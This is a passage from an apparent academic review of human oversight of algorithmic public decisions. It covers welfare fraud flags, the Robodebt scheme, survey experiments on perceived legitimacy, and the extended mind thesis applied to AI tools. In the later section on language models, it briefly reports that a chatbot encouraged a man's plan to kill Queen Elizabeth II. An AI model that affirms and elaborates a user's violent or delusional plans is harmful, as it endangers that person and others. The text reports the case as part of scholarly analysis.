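The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of the language models that agencies are now trying out. AI has improved greatly since then, so there are probably more tasks today in which a human reviewer would lower accuracy. But the results varied widely, and algorithms are not always more accurate than people. In the study of the Public Safety Assessment, judges misclassified fewer defendants than the tool did. The experiments also focused on one way of dividing the work. In more than 95 percent of the combinations,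 a person received the AI's answer and made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

In the hotel-review task, people and the AI both had only the review itself to judge from. A welfare officer can also ring an employer or ask the claimant for a payslip, which may give her information the model lacked. The finding that weaker predictors make poor reviewers is much less worrying if the reviewer's job is to collect facts rather than to predict.

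### What Australia took out

The Robodebt scheme, which spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, removed this kind of fact-finding. Before the scheme, compliance officers looked into mismatches between tax records and reported income, and could ask an employer what a person had earned and when. The automated system skipped that step and left recipients to prove the debts wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

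Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Automated States*, put the cost of the affair at A$1.8 billion. The judge who approved a class action settlement called it a "massive failure of public administration" that should have been obvious to the senior officials and the minister responsible. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal whose members had the expertise to untangle the calculations, but few had the knowledge or resources to do so, and tribunals corrected only about one in 2,000 debts. When recipients did win, the department could accept the loss in that case and continue the scheme. Critics who say that the government "gamed" the process are referring partly to this practice. The scheme ended only after court challenges.

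Under Robodebt, an officer's signature on each debt would not have helped, because an officer who confirmed the debt by repeating the averaging would have got the same wrong answer. The old procedure protected people because somebody looked for evidence from outside the calculation. Bednarz and Zalnieriute contrast Robodebt with a Swedish student support programme, where case officers explained differences in income and let students correct inaccurate information immediately.

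The tribunals made only a tiny share of the corrections, which is also a reason to doubt laws that offer human review only on request. These laws leave people to seek review themselves after the harm has begun, and those who most need their money back are often the least able to do so.

### Five hundred flags

An example shows the difference between signing off on a model's flags and checking them. Suppose the welfare office receives 10,000 claims, 200 of them fraudulent, and its model flags 500, including 160 of the fraudulent ones. The model classifies more than 96 percent of all claims correctly, but 340 of its 500 flags, about two in three, fall on honest people because honest claims are so much more common than fraudulent ones.

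One reviewer is busy and upholds a random 95 percent of the flags. Another looks for independent evidence on each flagged claim and cancels 70 percent of the wrong flags. He also cancels 10 percent of the right ones because the evidence is sometimes misleading.

| | Honest people suspended | Fraudulent claims stopped | Flags cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 340 | 160 | 0 |
| Upholds 95% at random | 323 | 152 | 25 |
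| Checks independent evidence | 102 | 144 | 254 |

The first reviewer spares 17 of the 340 honest people and lets eight fraudsters go, so 32 percent of suspensions are justified, the same as before review. Yet a person has formally reviewed every decision and overruled the model 25 times. The second reviewer spares 238 honest people but lets 16 fraudsters go, and nearly 59 percent of the remaining suspensions are justified. Neither reviewer catches the 40 fraudulent claims that the model never flagged.

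An agency therefore cannot tell good review from bad by counting how often its staff disagree with the algorithm. European and British guidance reasonably treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. But a reviewer who cancelled 254 flags at random would still leave about 167 honest people without money and would stop only about 79 fraudulent claims. The useful figure is the difference between the share of wrong flags a reviewer cancels and the share of correct flags she cancels. An agency could measure this by adding test files to her caseload whose correct answers it already knows.

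The assumed rates of 70 and 10 percent would also be hard to achieve. In the closest comparison from Allegheny, workers overrode 43 percent of the mistaken "mandatory" labels and 34 percent of all "mandatory" labels. Those workers were judging the danger to a child, which is harder to check than a wage, but an office should not assume that its staff will do much better until it has tested them.

### Time, information and authority

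The second reviewer needs enough time to check each flag properly. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, 500 flags take 375 hours, or about ten weeks of one officer's work. Signing each one after a two-minute glance takes less than 17 hours in total. An agency that bought the model to save staff time will be tempted to allow only enough time for the glance, and research on automation bias suggests that time pressure makes people rely more on the machine.

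He also needs information from outside the model. If a payroll file wrongly lists someone else's wages under the claimant's name, he won't find the error by checking the same file. He needs the underlying records, a way to contact employers, and above all the claimant's own account. Green reports that people make better use of an algorithm when they have to reach a preliminary judgment before seeing its answer, so it may help if the office shows him the score only after he has read the file. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across their experiments, so explaining the score may not help him much, although the claimant may still be owed an explanation.

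Finally, the officer needs the authority to cancel a flag and no reason to fear using it. Australia sorts unemployed people with a statistical tool that caseworkers have little scope to override, while Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia leave the final decision to caseworkers. Formal authority may not be enough, because wrongly cancelling a flag is riskier for the officer than wrongly upholding one. If she cancels a flag and the claimant is later convicted of fraud, the file shows that she cancelled it. If she upholds a wrong flag, she will probably hear no more about it unless the claimant appeals. An office can reduce this pressure by requiring reasons for upholding a flag as well as for cancelling one, and by continuing to pay claimants until an officer has confirmed the suspension, so that a backlog of reviews doesn't hold up their payments.

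Without these conditions, review can protect the agency more than the public. Green describes the arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation, although he himself said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective had done poor work, but his superiors had chosen the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition offers some protection against such scapegoating, since it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they had neither the knowledge nor the opportunity to prevent. Green would go further and require agencies to justify an algorithm and show that the proposed review works before using the algorithm.

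### Danaher's two objections

Danaher's first doubt about human review is that the technology may make it impossible, since nobody can examine the reasoning of a non-interpretable model. A law could permit only interpretable systems, with some loss of accuracy, but the companies and agencies that benefit from opaque ones would resist it. The law would be especially hard to impose once opaque systems were in use.

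In the welfare example, the second reviewer checks whether the claimant had undeclared earnings, which he can find out without knowing why the model flagged her. This suggests that a decision can be reviewable even when the model is opaque, provided that the decision depends on facts a person can establish independently.

Many public decisions depend on predictions that a reviewer cannot check against existing records. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where people could in principle discover the right answer now, from prognostic ones, which concern what somebody will do. A judge who sees that a defendant has a high risk of reoffending can correct an error in his criminal record and listen to his lawyer, but no document can show whether he will reoffend. She can only weigh her own prediction against the model's, and Danaher's objection still largely applies in such cases.

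His other objection is that even if people can make a system interpretable, hardly any citizens would have the knowledge to review it. Citizens and courts would have to rely on specialists to tell them what the algorithm does, and would seldom have the confidence to challenge them. The result would be rule by experts (epistocracy) in place of rule by algorithms (algocracy).

One reply is that people already depend on experts for nearly every complicated public decision. Danaher agrees that they do, but regards this dependence as a compromise we should give up if we can. He also fears that algorithms will upset the compromise by widening the gap between the people who control large collections of data and the people the data describe.

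The objection applies more to some parts of review than to others. It takes specialists to audit the model's error rates or discover that it penalises people with irregular earnings, but an ordinary caseworker or the claimant can compare a payslip with a declaration. Danaher discusses a proposal by the technology scholar Kate Crawford and the legal scholar Jason Schultz that would give people notice that an algorithm has singled them out, a hearing at which they can examine the evidence and the logic used against them, and an appeal to an impartial judge. A claimant might need an expert to understand the logic, but not to point out that the wages in her file belong to somebody else.

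## Do citizens accept decisions made with algorithms?

Governments often promise human review to keep the public's trust. To find out whether it does, researchers study perceived legitimacy, mostly with vignette experiments. Randomly assigned groups read different short descriptions of how a decision is made and then rate it.

### Measuring perceived legitimacy

Many of these experiments use Fritz Scharpf's distinction between *input* legitimacy, which depends on citizens' influence, and *output* legitimacy, which depends on results. They add a third kind, *throughput* legitimacy, a term associated with the political scientist Vivien Schmidt. It depends on how well the process in between works, including how open and accountable it is. At the welfare office, input legitimacy would depend on whether the public had a say in the rules for suspending payments, throughput legitimacy on whether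 officers handled cases properly, and output legitimacy on whether the office stopped fraud without harming honest claimants.

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, measured the three kinds of legitimacy with statements that people rate from 1 (do not agree) to 5 (agree). A typical input statement is "People like me could influence the decision-making process". For throughput, people rate whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Output has two parts: whether the process can achieve its goals, and whether the respondent accepts, agrees with and is satisfied with the decision.

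The throughput statements cover less than the definition, because they leave out whether respondents understood the process or could hold anyone to account for it. People could therefore give an opaque procedure a high score without knowing how it works. The input statements are closer to questions of fact, since a low score is correct if citizens had no influence on the decision.

### Replacing politicians or advising them

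In April 2019, Starke and Lünich asked 572 volunteers from a German online panel to read about how the European Union divides its annual budget. One group read that politicians decide, as they do now. Another read that an algorithm decides, and a third read that an algorithm proposes a budget, which politicians then pass. All three groups saw the same pie chart of spending. The table shows how far the ratings differed from those for politicians alone, in points on the five-point scale.

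| | Algorithm alone | Algorithm proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput legitimacy | −0.35 | no significant difference |
| Achieving the goals | −0.22 | no significant difference |
| Accepting the decision | −0.35 | no significant difference |

These effects are fairly small. The largest, on input legitimacy, has an effect size *r* of 0.25, so the arrangement accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in those two groups' ratings. Respondents thought the algorithm would give them even less say than politicians do, though they also rated politicians low on input legitimacy, at an average of 1.90 out of 5.

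Respondents thought the same budget less likely to achieve its goals if an algorithm alone had drawn it up, although Starke and Lünich had expected people to credit the algorithm with better results. People's ratings of an outcome therefore depend partly on who produced it, and an agency cannot assume that good results will earn it output legitimacy with the public.

A later experiment found a similar pattern when the algorithm advises. *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports a summer 2022 survey of 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, a citizens' council selected the sites. In the other, an AI system proposed them using data that included local acceptance of wind power. A regional authority had the final say in both. The AI version scored 0.23 points lower on input legitimacy. The estimated difference on throughput legitimacy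 was 0.01 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.11), so any real difference is probably very small. Neither measure of output legitimacy differed significantly.

People felt they had less influence through the AI system than through a council, even though the system took residents' opinions into account. This makes sense if participation means that one's own judgment can affect the outcome, because residents whose views are included in a dataset have not been asked to judge anything. However, Lünich and colleagues stress that the two versions differed in more than the use of AI. German planners do not routinely convene citizens' councils, and the gap might have been smaller if the AI system had been compared with ordinary administration.

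### How much human involvement people want

The budget and wind experiments concerned policies for whole populations, but child protection officials, like welfare officials, make decisions about particular families. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports randomised experiments on automated decisions in Finnish child protection services, with 842 senior public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. The experiments varied how transparent the algorithm was and how much discretion people kept over the decision. Increasing either one raised perceived legitimacy in both groups, and the effects were larger among administrators.

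That last result was not fully expected. *AI in the Public Eye*, a conference paper describing the design of a Finnish citizen experiment on needs assessments in child welfare, predicted that the public would value disclosure of the algorithm more than civil servants did. The administrators may have reacted more strongly because they know from their own work what discretion is for and have an interest in keeping it. Officials who judge by their own reactions may therefore overestimate how much these safeguards reassure the public.

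"Human discretion" can range from reviewing every case afresh to checking one occasionally. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) distinguished between these two in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*. They recruited 1,598 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and described decisions about where to send police patrols, which pupils to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about all three decisions under one of four arrangements, then rated the fairness of each procedure and the accuracy of the prediction behind it from 1 to 7.

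| Arrangement | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Official always analyses the case as well as the algorithm | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Official usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone, and no official can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants distinguished real from occasional involvement, rating the second arrangement significantly higher than the third. But they rated an official who usually relies on the algorithm about as fair as one who does all the work. The effects were again small, and every arrangement scored above the midpoint of the scale.

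Participants rated full involvement as fairer partly because they believed that an official and an algorithm together make better predictions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that this belief is often wrong when the AI is the better predictor. Participants expected an algorithm deciding alone to be about as accurate as an official, but still rated it as less fair. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that this objection is not mainly about mistakes, so an agency could not expect to remove it by publishing lower error rates.

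### When people prefer the algorithm

In some experiments, most people choose the algorithm. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports a paid online experiment with participants in Britain and Germany, in which either a person or an algorithm decided how to redistribute money. Over 60 percent preferred the algorithm, but concern about human bias did not drive the choice. Participants still viewed the decisions made by people more favourably. People can therefore choose one decision-maker in advance and like the other's decisions better, and a survey that measured only one of these forms of acceptance would miss the difference.

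Distrust of particular officials can also make an algorithm attractive. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local police employed too few Black officers. This gives some support to Tal Zarsky's view that automation may appeal to minorities who cannot count on human officials to favour them. It also means that a population's average rating can hide opposite opinions.

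One opinion poll gives an even more favourable picture of AI. CleanTechnica's *study suggests people trust ai more that government and social media* (2026) reports a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project in which 58 percent of people trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives, and 37 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf. Earlier polls found less enthusiasm. In 2019, 25 percent of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and in a German survey published in 2023 about 15 percent favoured using AI in political decisions. These polls asked different questions, so they do not establish a trend. The greater trust in chatbots may also reflect distrust of politicians more than confidence in AI. People who think that AI would decide better have not necessarily agreed that it should be in charge, which is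 Estlund's distinction between being correct and being the boss.

### Stakes and favourable outcomes

The evidence is mixed on whether people are less willing to accept algorithms for serious decisions than for minor ones. In research that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review, Araujo and colleagues found that people judged algorithms fairer than officials when the consequences were severe, such as a criminal charge rather than a parking fine. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that people considered a human judge fairer than an algorithmic one in cases ranging from a consumer refund to a prison sentence.

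The complexity of the task may matter more than the stakes. Nagtegaal found that public employees considered algorithms fairer for simple tasks and people fairer for complex ones that are hard to quantify. In *Legit or Not*, a student thesis with 164 participants, Sanchez Velez (2025) found much the same among Dutch citizens judging local government decisions, as well as lower ratings when nobody oversaw the algorithm. Stakes and complexity often rise together. A prosecution, for example, is both more serious and more complicated than a parking fine. If an experiment changes both at once, researchers cannot tell which one people are reacting to.

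Claims of an emergency may not do much to make algorithmic decisions seem legitimate either. Lünich and colleagues showed some participants a quotation from Germany's economics minister describing energy as a weapon in an economic conflict. These participants noticed the reference to security, but it did not make the AI-supported procedure seem more legitimate compared with the citizens' council. Lünich and colleagues caution that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already made energy look like a security matter to many participants who did not see the quotation.

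In that experiment, ratings varied far more with people's support for the policy than with the procedure used. With other factors held constant, people who were one point more favourable to wind power rated the decision 0.88 points higher. They also rated the process 0.48 points higher, although the process was the same. People held these attitudes before the experiment, so the figures are correlations, but they fit earlier research in which people who disliked a court's ruling thought less of the court. A government that reports public confidence in the fairness of its procedure may therefore have partly measured the policy's popularity.

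### From short scenarios to real decisions

Someone who reads 250 words about a budget has nothing to lose if the procedure is bad. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want the procedure used in a case that affected them personally, and the answers barely differed from those about the general public. This is only modest reassurance, because imagining being refused a school place is different from being refused one. Participants also rated each procedure without knowing the outcome of any case, whereas welfare claimants usually start thinking about the procedure after the office has stopped their payments.

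Participants in these experiments also learn things that the public seldom knows. They read exactly how often the official looks at the case, while people whose compensation New Zealand's injury insurer reviews may not know that a model picked their file. The experiments therefore measure what people think of a procedure after reading a description of it. The public may be calmer because it has heard nothing about the procedure, or much angrier because it has heard about a scandal.

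The order of questions can change people's opinions of human and AI decision-makers, even without new facts. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a hiring experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. People who first thought about AI became more critical of human decision-makers, while those who first considered discrimination by human recruiters worried less about discrimination by AI. This suggests that ratings depend partly on the comparison people have in mind.

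The samples also limit the results. The budget study relied on unpaid volunteers, 59 percent of whom had been to university, and 63 percent of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants were men. Both German experiments took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the participants lacked the daily experience of AI that many people now have. The direction of the main findings is more trustworthy than their size, because people in quite different settings rated procedures lower when an algorithm decided alone and higher when officials were closely involved. The study of redistribution shows, however, that this pattern does not always hold.

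### What acceptance shows

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach give two reasons why citizens' perceptions matter for how a state ought to govern. A democracy should respond in some way to the procedures its citizens want, and people who consider a procedure fair are more likely to obey its decisions. Neither reason implies that a popular procedure is rightful.

Suppose the welfare office tells claimants that an officer reviews every flag, and most of them approve in a survey. They would probably approve just as much if the reviewer were the busy officer who upholds nearly every flag without checking it, because they would have been told the same thing. If their approval doesn't depend on whether the review works, it cannot establish that the procedure is legitimate.

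Claimants' approval does not make the office's procedure legitimate, even on David Beetham's view, which ties legitimacy to people's beliefs. Claimants approve of review because they believe it catches mistakes. If it catches hardly any, the procedure fails by their own standards.

Majority approval is also weak evidence because most people who answer a survey about welfare fraud will never have a payment suspended, so they can approve of a procedure whose burdens fall on others. Estlund requires acceptability to all qualified points of view, and an average of 5.2 out of 7 does not meet that requirement if the people who object have good grounds. Stone and Mittelstadt would add that a survey about fairness does not cover legitimacy.

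Widespread rejection is harder for a government to dismiss. On the instrumental account, it threatens the results, because claimants who distrust the office may stop answering its letters or reporting changes in their earnings. On the procedural account, people may be rejecting the procedure because it gives them no say or no reasons, and if so, they are right that the procedure is defective. On Estlund's view, rejection also matters unless the government can show that the objections deserve no weight.

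A majority can still be wrong to reject a procedure. People may underestimate an algorithm's accuracy, or dislike it because its decisions no longer favour them. A government that wants to keep an unpopular system should therefore find out what people object to and respond publicly. An independent audit of accuracy can address the concern that the model makes more mistakes than officers do, but not an objection to having no hearing.

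Researchers could make survey approval more informative by telling participants how many wrong flags officers cancel, how long wrongly suspended claimants wait for their money, and which groups the model flags most often. They could also report the answers of people on benefits separately. Approval from claimants who knew these facts would be much better evidence than approval of a statement that a human makes the final decision.

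## Can a tool be part of a person's mind?

Laws on human review treat an official and her software as separate, so that she can check it. Some philosophers doubt that people and their tools are always separate. According to the *extended mind thesis*, things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind. If a welfare officer's software became part of her mind in the way her memory is, relying on it would no longer be deference, since people do not defer to their own memories. That would not settle whether she also understood her decisions.

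### Turning shapes on a screen

*The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), begins with a person who judges whether shapes on a screen would fit into sockets. She could rotate a shape in her head or press a button to rotate it on the screen. In an imagined future, she could also use a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does.

Using the implant seems to be thinking, just as turning the shape in her head is. But the button triggers the same computation as the implant, and the main difference is that the implant is inside her skull. Clark and Chalmers argue that appealing to this difference begs the question, because the dispute is about whether the mind ends at the skull.

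The button for turning shapes already exists in Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time needed to select it. They also found that players often turn a shape to find out whether it will fit, not just to get it into position. They call this an *epistemic action*, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier.

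Clark and Chalmers generalise from such cases with what later writers call the *parity principle*. On this principle, a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it does something that we would readily call part of her thinking had it happened in her head. The principle helps to free us from what Clark, quoted in *Extended active inference*, calls "biochauvinistic prejudices".

One objection is that real thinking uses only what people carry with them everywhere, and a Tetris player does not always have the button with her. Clark and Chalmers see some merit in this, but conclude only that a tool must be reliably available to count as part of the mind. Sleep and alcohol temporarily impair the brain's abilities too, and engineers used to carry slide rules everywhere.

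### Otto's notebook

The Tetris argument is about mental processes. Someone could accept that part of a player's thinking happens on the screen and still hold that all her beliefs are in her brain. Clark and Chalmers therefore give a second argument, about beliefs.

In a thought experiment by Clark and Chalmers, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed the museum was there even before she recalled it, just as people believe many things they are not thinking about. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed the museum was there before he looked, because the notebook does for him what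 memory does for Inga.

Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto only believed that the address was in his notebook. They say this explanation takes "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory contained the address, and Otto uses his notebook as constantly as she uses her memory. They also imagine a twin whose brain and body are exactly like Otto's but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the two men seem to have different beliefs even though nothing inside their heads differs.

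The notebook meets four conditions:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it might contain something relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he finds.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three conditions crucial but are unsure about the fourth, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. A guidebook that a tourist opens once would not meet the conditions. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail too, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them, and trusting. Many people now fit that description. They also saw no reason in principle why another person, such as a spouse or an accountant, could not hold some of a person's beliefs.

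### What makes something a belief?

Both arguments rest on *functionalism*, the view that something is a belief or a memory because of the role it plays, including what causes it and how it affects behaviour, rather than what it is made of. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) connects the thesis to the idea that the mind is like software that can run on different kinds of hardware. If so, some of that hardware could be outside the body.

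Functionalism does not settle Otto's case, however, because people can describe the function of memory in more or less detail. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, accepts functionalism but denies that the notebook has the same function as Inga's memory. Human memory reconstructs the past and helps to regulate what a person accepts as true. If Inga learns that a museum has moved, for example, she may revise several other plans without effort, while Otto's old entry stays unchanged until he crosses it out.

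A defender can describe memory's function more loosely, as storing information and making it available to guide action. An alien whose memory kept perfect copies would still remember things, even though human memory doesn't work that way. But functionalism alone does not determine how detailed the description should be. A very loose description would count any library as memory, while a very detailed one would mean that only humans can remember.

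### Tools that do what brains do not

Later defenders of the thesis, including the philosopher John Sutton, stopped requiring a tool to resemble anything in the brain. On this *complementarity* view, tools extend the mind by adding abilities that the brain lacks. *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (Heersmink, 2014) explains that brains blend memories with one another and update them, whereas writing stays as it is, which is why people write things down. Similarly, designers sketch because it is hard to notice new forms in a mental image, and a writer with a word processor can rearrange an argument too long to hold in her head. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) mentions research on actors at the Globe Theatre, who used props, diagrams of the plot and their positions on stage to remember an enormous number of parts.

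The complementarity view fits real tools better than the parity principle does, but it gives up the principle's test for what counts as part of the mind. Coffee also does something for thinking that the brain cannot do alone, yet it is not part of anyone's mind. Heersmink accepts that complementing the brain is not enough to make something part of the mind. If it were, the theory would face the objection of *cognitive bloat*, which is that it would count almost everything useful as part of the mind.

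Heersmink instead proposes eight dimensions along which a tool can be more or less integrated with its user. One is the flow of information. It runs one way from a road sign to a driver, and both ways when a person writes a shopping list and later reads it. It is *reciprocal* when someone drafts an essay, because each sentence on the page affects what she writes next, and this ties her more closely to the tool than the other two kinds do. The other dimensions are reliability of access, durability of the relationship, trust, ease of use, ease of understanding the information, how far the tool is tailored to its user, and how far it transforms her abilities. Heersmink sets no threshold at which a tool becomes part of a mind, and thinks there is a grey area.

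### Connected to a mind or part of one?

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being connected to a mind is different from being part of it. A kettle boils water only while it draws power from the grid, but the power station is not part of the kettle. They also suggest that outside objects, unlike thoughts, get their meaning from people's conventions. The words in Otto's notebook, for example, have meaning only because people use them in a certain way.

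Clark replies that the notebook need not think by itself. No single brain cell thinks either, and what matters is the part each plays in the whole system. On the objection about meaning, he replies that people also use conventional symbols in their heads, for instance when they do sums. This is a good answer to the charge that the thesis turns notebooks into thinkers. It is less clear why meeting Clark and Chalmers's conditions, rather than some others, should make a tool connected to a mind part of that mind. They arrived at the conditions by looking at what makes Otto's case persuasive, so a critic who finds the case unpersuasive has little reason to accept them.

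Robert Rupert argues that the extended-mind thesis is unnecessary. On the rival view, *embedded* cognition, minds depend heavily on their surroundings but do not include them. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, the two views differ because only extended-mind theorists hold that parts of the environment can be literal parts of a mind. Both views predict that Otto will be lost without his notebook. Rupert adds that notebooks lack some features of human memory that psychologists want to explain. For example, people who have memorised one set of word pairs find it harder to learn new partners for the same words. A theory that treats brains and notebooks as the same kind of memory would have to leave out such findings.

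Defenders of complementarity never claimed that the two kinds of memory were alike, so the word pairs don't count against their view. They can answer the rest of Rupert's argument by repeating that it is needlessly complicated to mention the notebook every time we explain what Otto does. That reply is convincing when the tool stays the same. But suppose an officer approves one claim on Monday and refuses a very similar one on Tuesday because a supplier updated her software overnight. We can't explain the difference without mentioning the software, so for tools that change, the simplicity argument favours Rupert.

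Kim Sterelny thinks most tools are better described as *scaffolding*, outside support that helps a mind work without being part of it. Sterelny treats cases like Otto's as one extreme of a wide range. Most things that shape how people think, such as maps, timetables and textbooks, are shared by many users and not tailored to any one of them. Other people can also interfere with information kept in shared spaces, so people have reason to be more wary of it than of their own memory. Heersmink describes an Australian advertisement in which a parent shops from a list on a phone while a child at home secretly adds things to it.

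Osler and Heersmink can accept much of this, since they think integration comes in degrees. Whether a tool counts as part of someone's mind may not matter much for some practical questions, though it matters a great deal for others. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an AI system is only scaffolding, anyone who disrupts a person's use of it in reasoning needs a justification proportionate to what they cut off. But Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be morally as serious as interfering with the person. If that were true of an officer's software, her employer would need far better reasons to replace it than to replace ordinary office equipment.

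### AI extenders

Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a *cognitive extender* as something outside the body that is coupled to a person and improves her thinking, and whose loss leaves her thinking no better, or even worse, than before she had it. An *AI extender* is one that uses AI. They write A[E] for a person A extended by a tool E, and A + E for a person A and a system E that merely work together.

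Someone who has a program translate a novel has *outsourced* the work. If she studies the translation and learns new turns of phrase, she has *internalised* them and no longer needs the program for them. Her mind is *extended* if she uses the program interactively and regularly, leaves the easy sentences to it, and has learned where it goes wrong. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen et al., 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on, gets around the city very well with it, and would be almost helpless without it.

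The words "more than all" in the definition refer to atrophy, in which a person ends up worse than she was before she had the tool. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) reviews a study of experienced doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 percent before they began using it to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect the rate. The evidence on older tools is somewhat reassuring, since two reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' skills.

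Losing an ability along with a tool does not prove that the tool was part of the mind. Someone reading at night can no longer read when her lamp fails, but few people would say that the lamp was part of her mind. Whether a tool counts as part of the mind therefore depends mostly on what "coupled" means, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold admit that the term has blurry boundaries.

### How a learned model differs from a notebook

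In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies the thesis to chatbots and similar systems, and argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". On this view, thinking with AI is natural, and people should judge its dangers and promises with that in mind. But a learned model differs from Otto's notebook in several ways that affect whether it meets the original conditions.

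A language model generates text that its user has never seen, so it fails the fourth condition, past endorsement. Otto's notebook met that condition because he wrote it himself. Clark and Chalmers had doubts about the condition, but without it Otto might count as believing every sentence in an encyclopedia he trusted and always carried. Otto could also have believed the address before he looked it up, because it was already in the notebook. A model's answer may not exist until someone asks for it, and may be different if she asks again. The argument about beliefs therefore applies to such models much less easily than the argument about processes. A defender could answer that human memory also reconstructs its contents on demand. Popple's objection to the notebook would then count in the model's favour, at least where the model gives the same answer every time.

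*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a separate category for this kind of work, "midtended" cognition, which lies between creation that a person intends and directs from within and processes that extend beyond her. Another difference, Osler points out, is that people experience chatbots partly as companions. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail spent weeks discussing a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot whose replies encouraged him. Osler argues that in such a case a delusion can be spread across a person and a chatbot. A notebook could have preserved Chail's false beliefs, but not elaborated on them or made them seem shared.

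Margondai and colleagues think the condition of automatic endorsement rules out language models, because people should check what a model produces, whereas Otto does not check his notebook. A model that someone uses well is therefore "consulted, not extended". They partly rely on a 2024 study in which models mostly reported 80 to 100 percent confidence whether or not they were right. Models have improved since then, and the objection will weaken as errors become rarer. Inga doesn't automatically endorse all her memories either, since she may ring a friend to confirm a date. Margondai and colleagues prefer the idea of AI extenders, which does not require automatic endorsement.

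Clark's own advice fits that idea better than it fits the 1998 condition. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that Clark calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", a set of critical practices to ensure that the thinking people hand over to AI improves their minds rather than degrades them. Oddly, an officer who accepts every output without thinking comes closer to meeting the 1998 condition than one who checks carefully. The condition may describe when a tool has become part of a person's mind, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to let that happen.

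Objections about updates and ownership are harder for a defender to answer. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes adding maintainability to the original conditions. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe a false entry that someone had slipped into his notebook, but did not answer. The same question arises each time a learned model is updated. If the model held some of the officer's beliefs, a software company could change her beliefs without her knowledge by updating it.

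One response is that this is absurd, so the model was never part of her mind. Another is that it is a real danger that calls for protection. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* discusses policies on who should own and control the technology that people think with, including the products of large technology companies. Hernández-Orallo and Vold hold that nobody should interfere with an extended mind without permission, or take part of it away because its user can no longer afford it. Telakivi and colleagues add that whoever controls the tool may also be able to collect data on its user's mental life. These protections suit a private person's own assistant, but they would be strange for software that an official uses on the public's behalf, because the public has an interest in being able to inspect, correct and switch off that software.

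### Can a model grow into its user?

The most ambitious recent defence of AI extension comes from Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*. Zhao argues that a system which starts out as a model *of* someone's thinking can gradually become part of it. Three criteria separate this from ordinary tool use:

- *Bidirectional adaptation*: the system learns how this particular user decides, she changes how she thinks in ways that depend on this particular system, and both changes continue to affect each other for at least six months.
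- *Functional equivalence*: people cannot tell the system's outputs from hers, it copes with new cases about as consistently as she does, and its internal structure corresponds to the structure of her judgments.
- *Causal coupling*: the system acts within her decisions, and the consequences come back to her.

Zhao writes the first criterion as I(H; A) > τ, where I(H; A) is the *mutual information* between the human's state H and the AI's state A, or how much knowing one would reduce uncertainty about the other, and τ is a threshold. A spell-checker scores low because its state hardly depends on how its user's thinking develops. Zhao also offers a way to tell whether a person's abilities have been extended or lost. If they have moved into the combined system, she and the AI together should do at least as well as she once did alone, even on unfamiliar problems.

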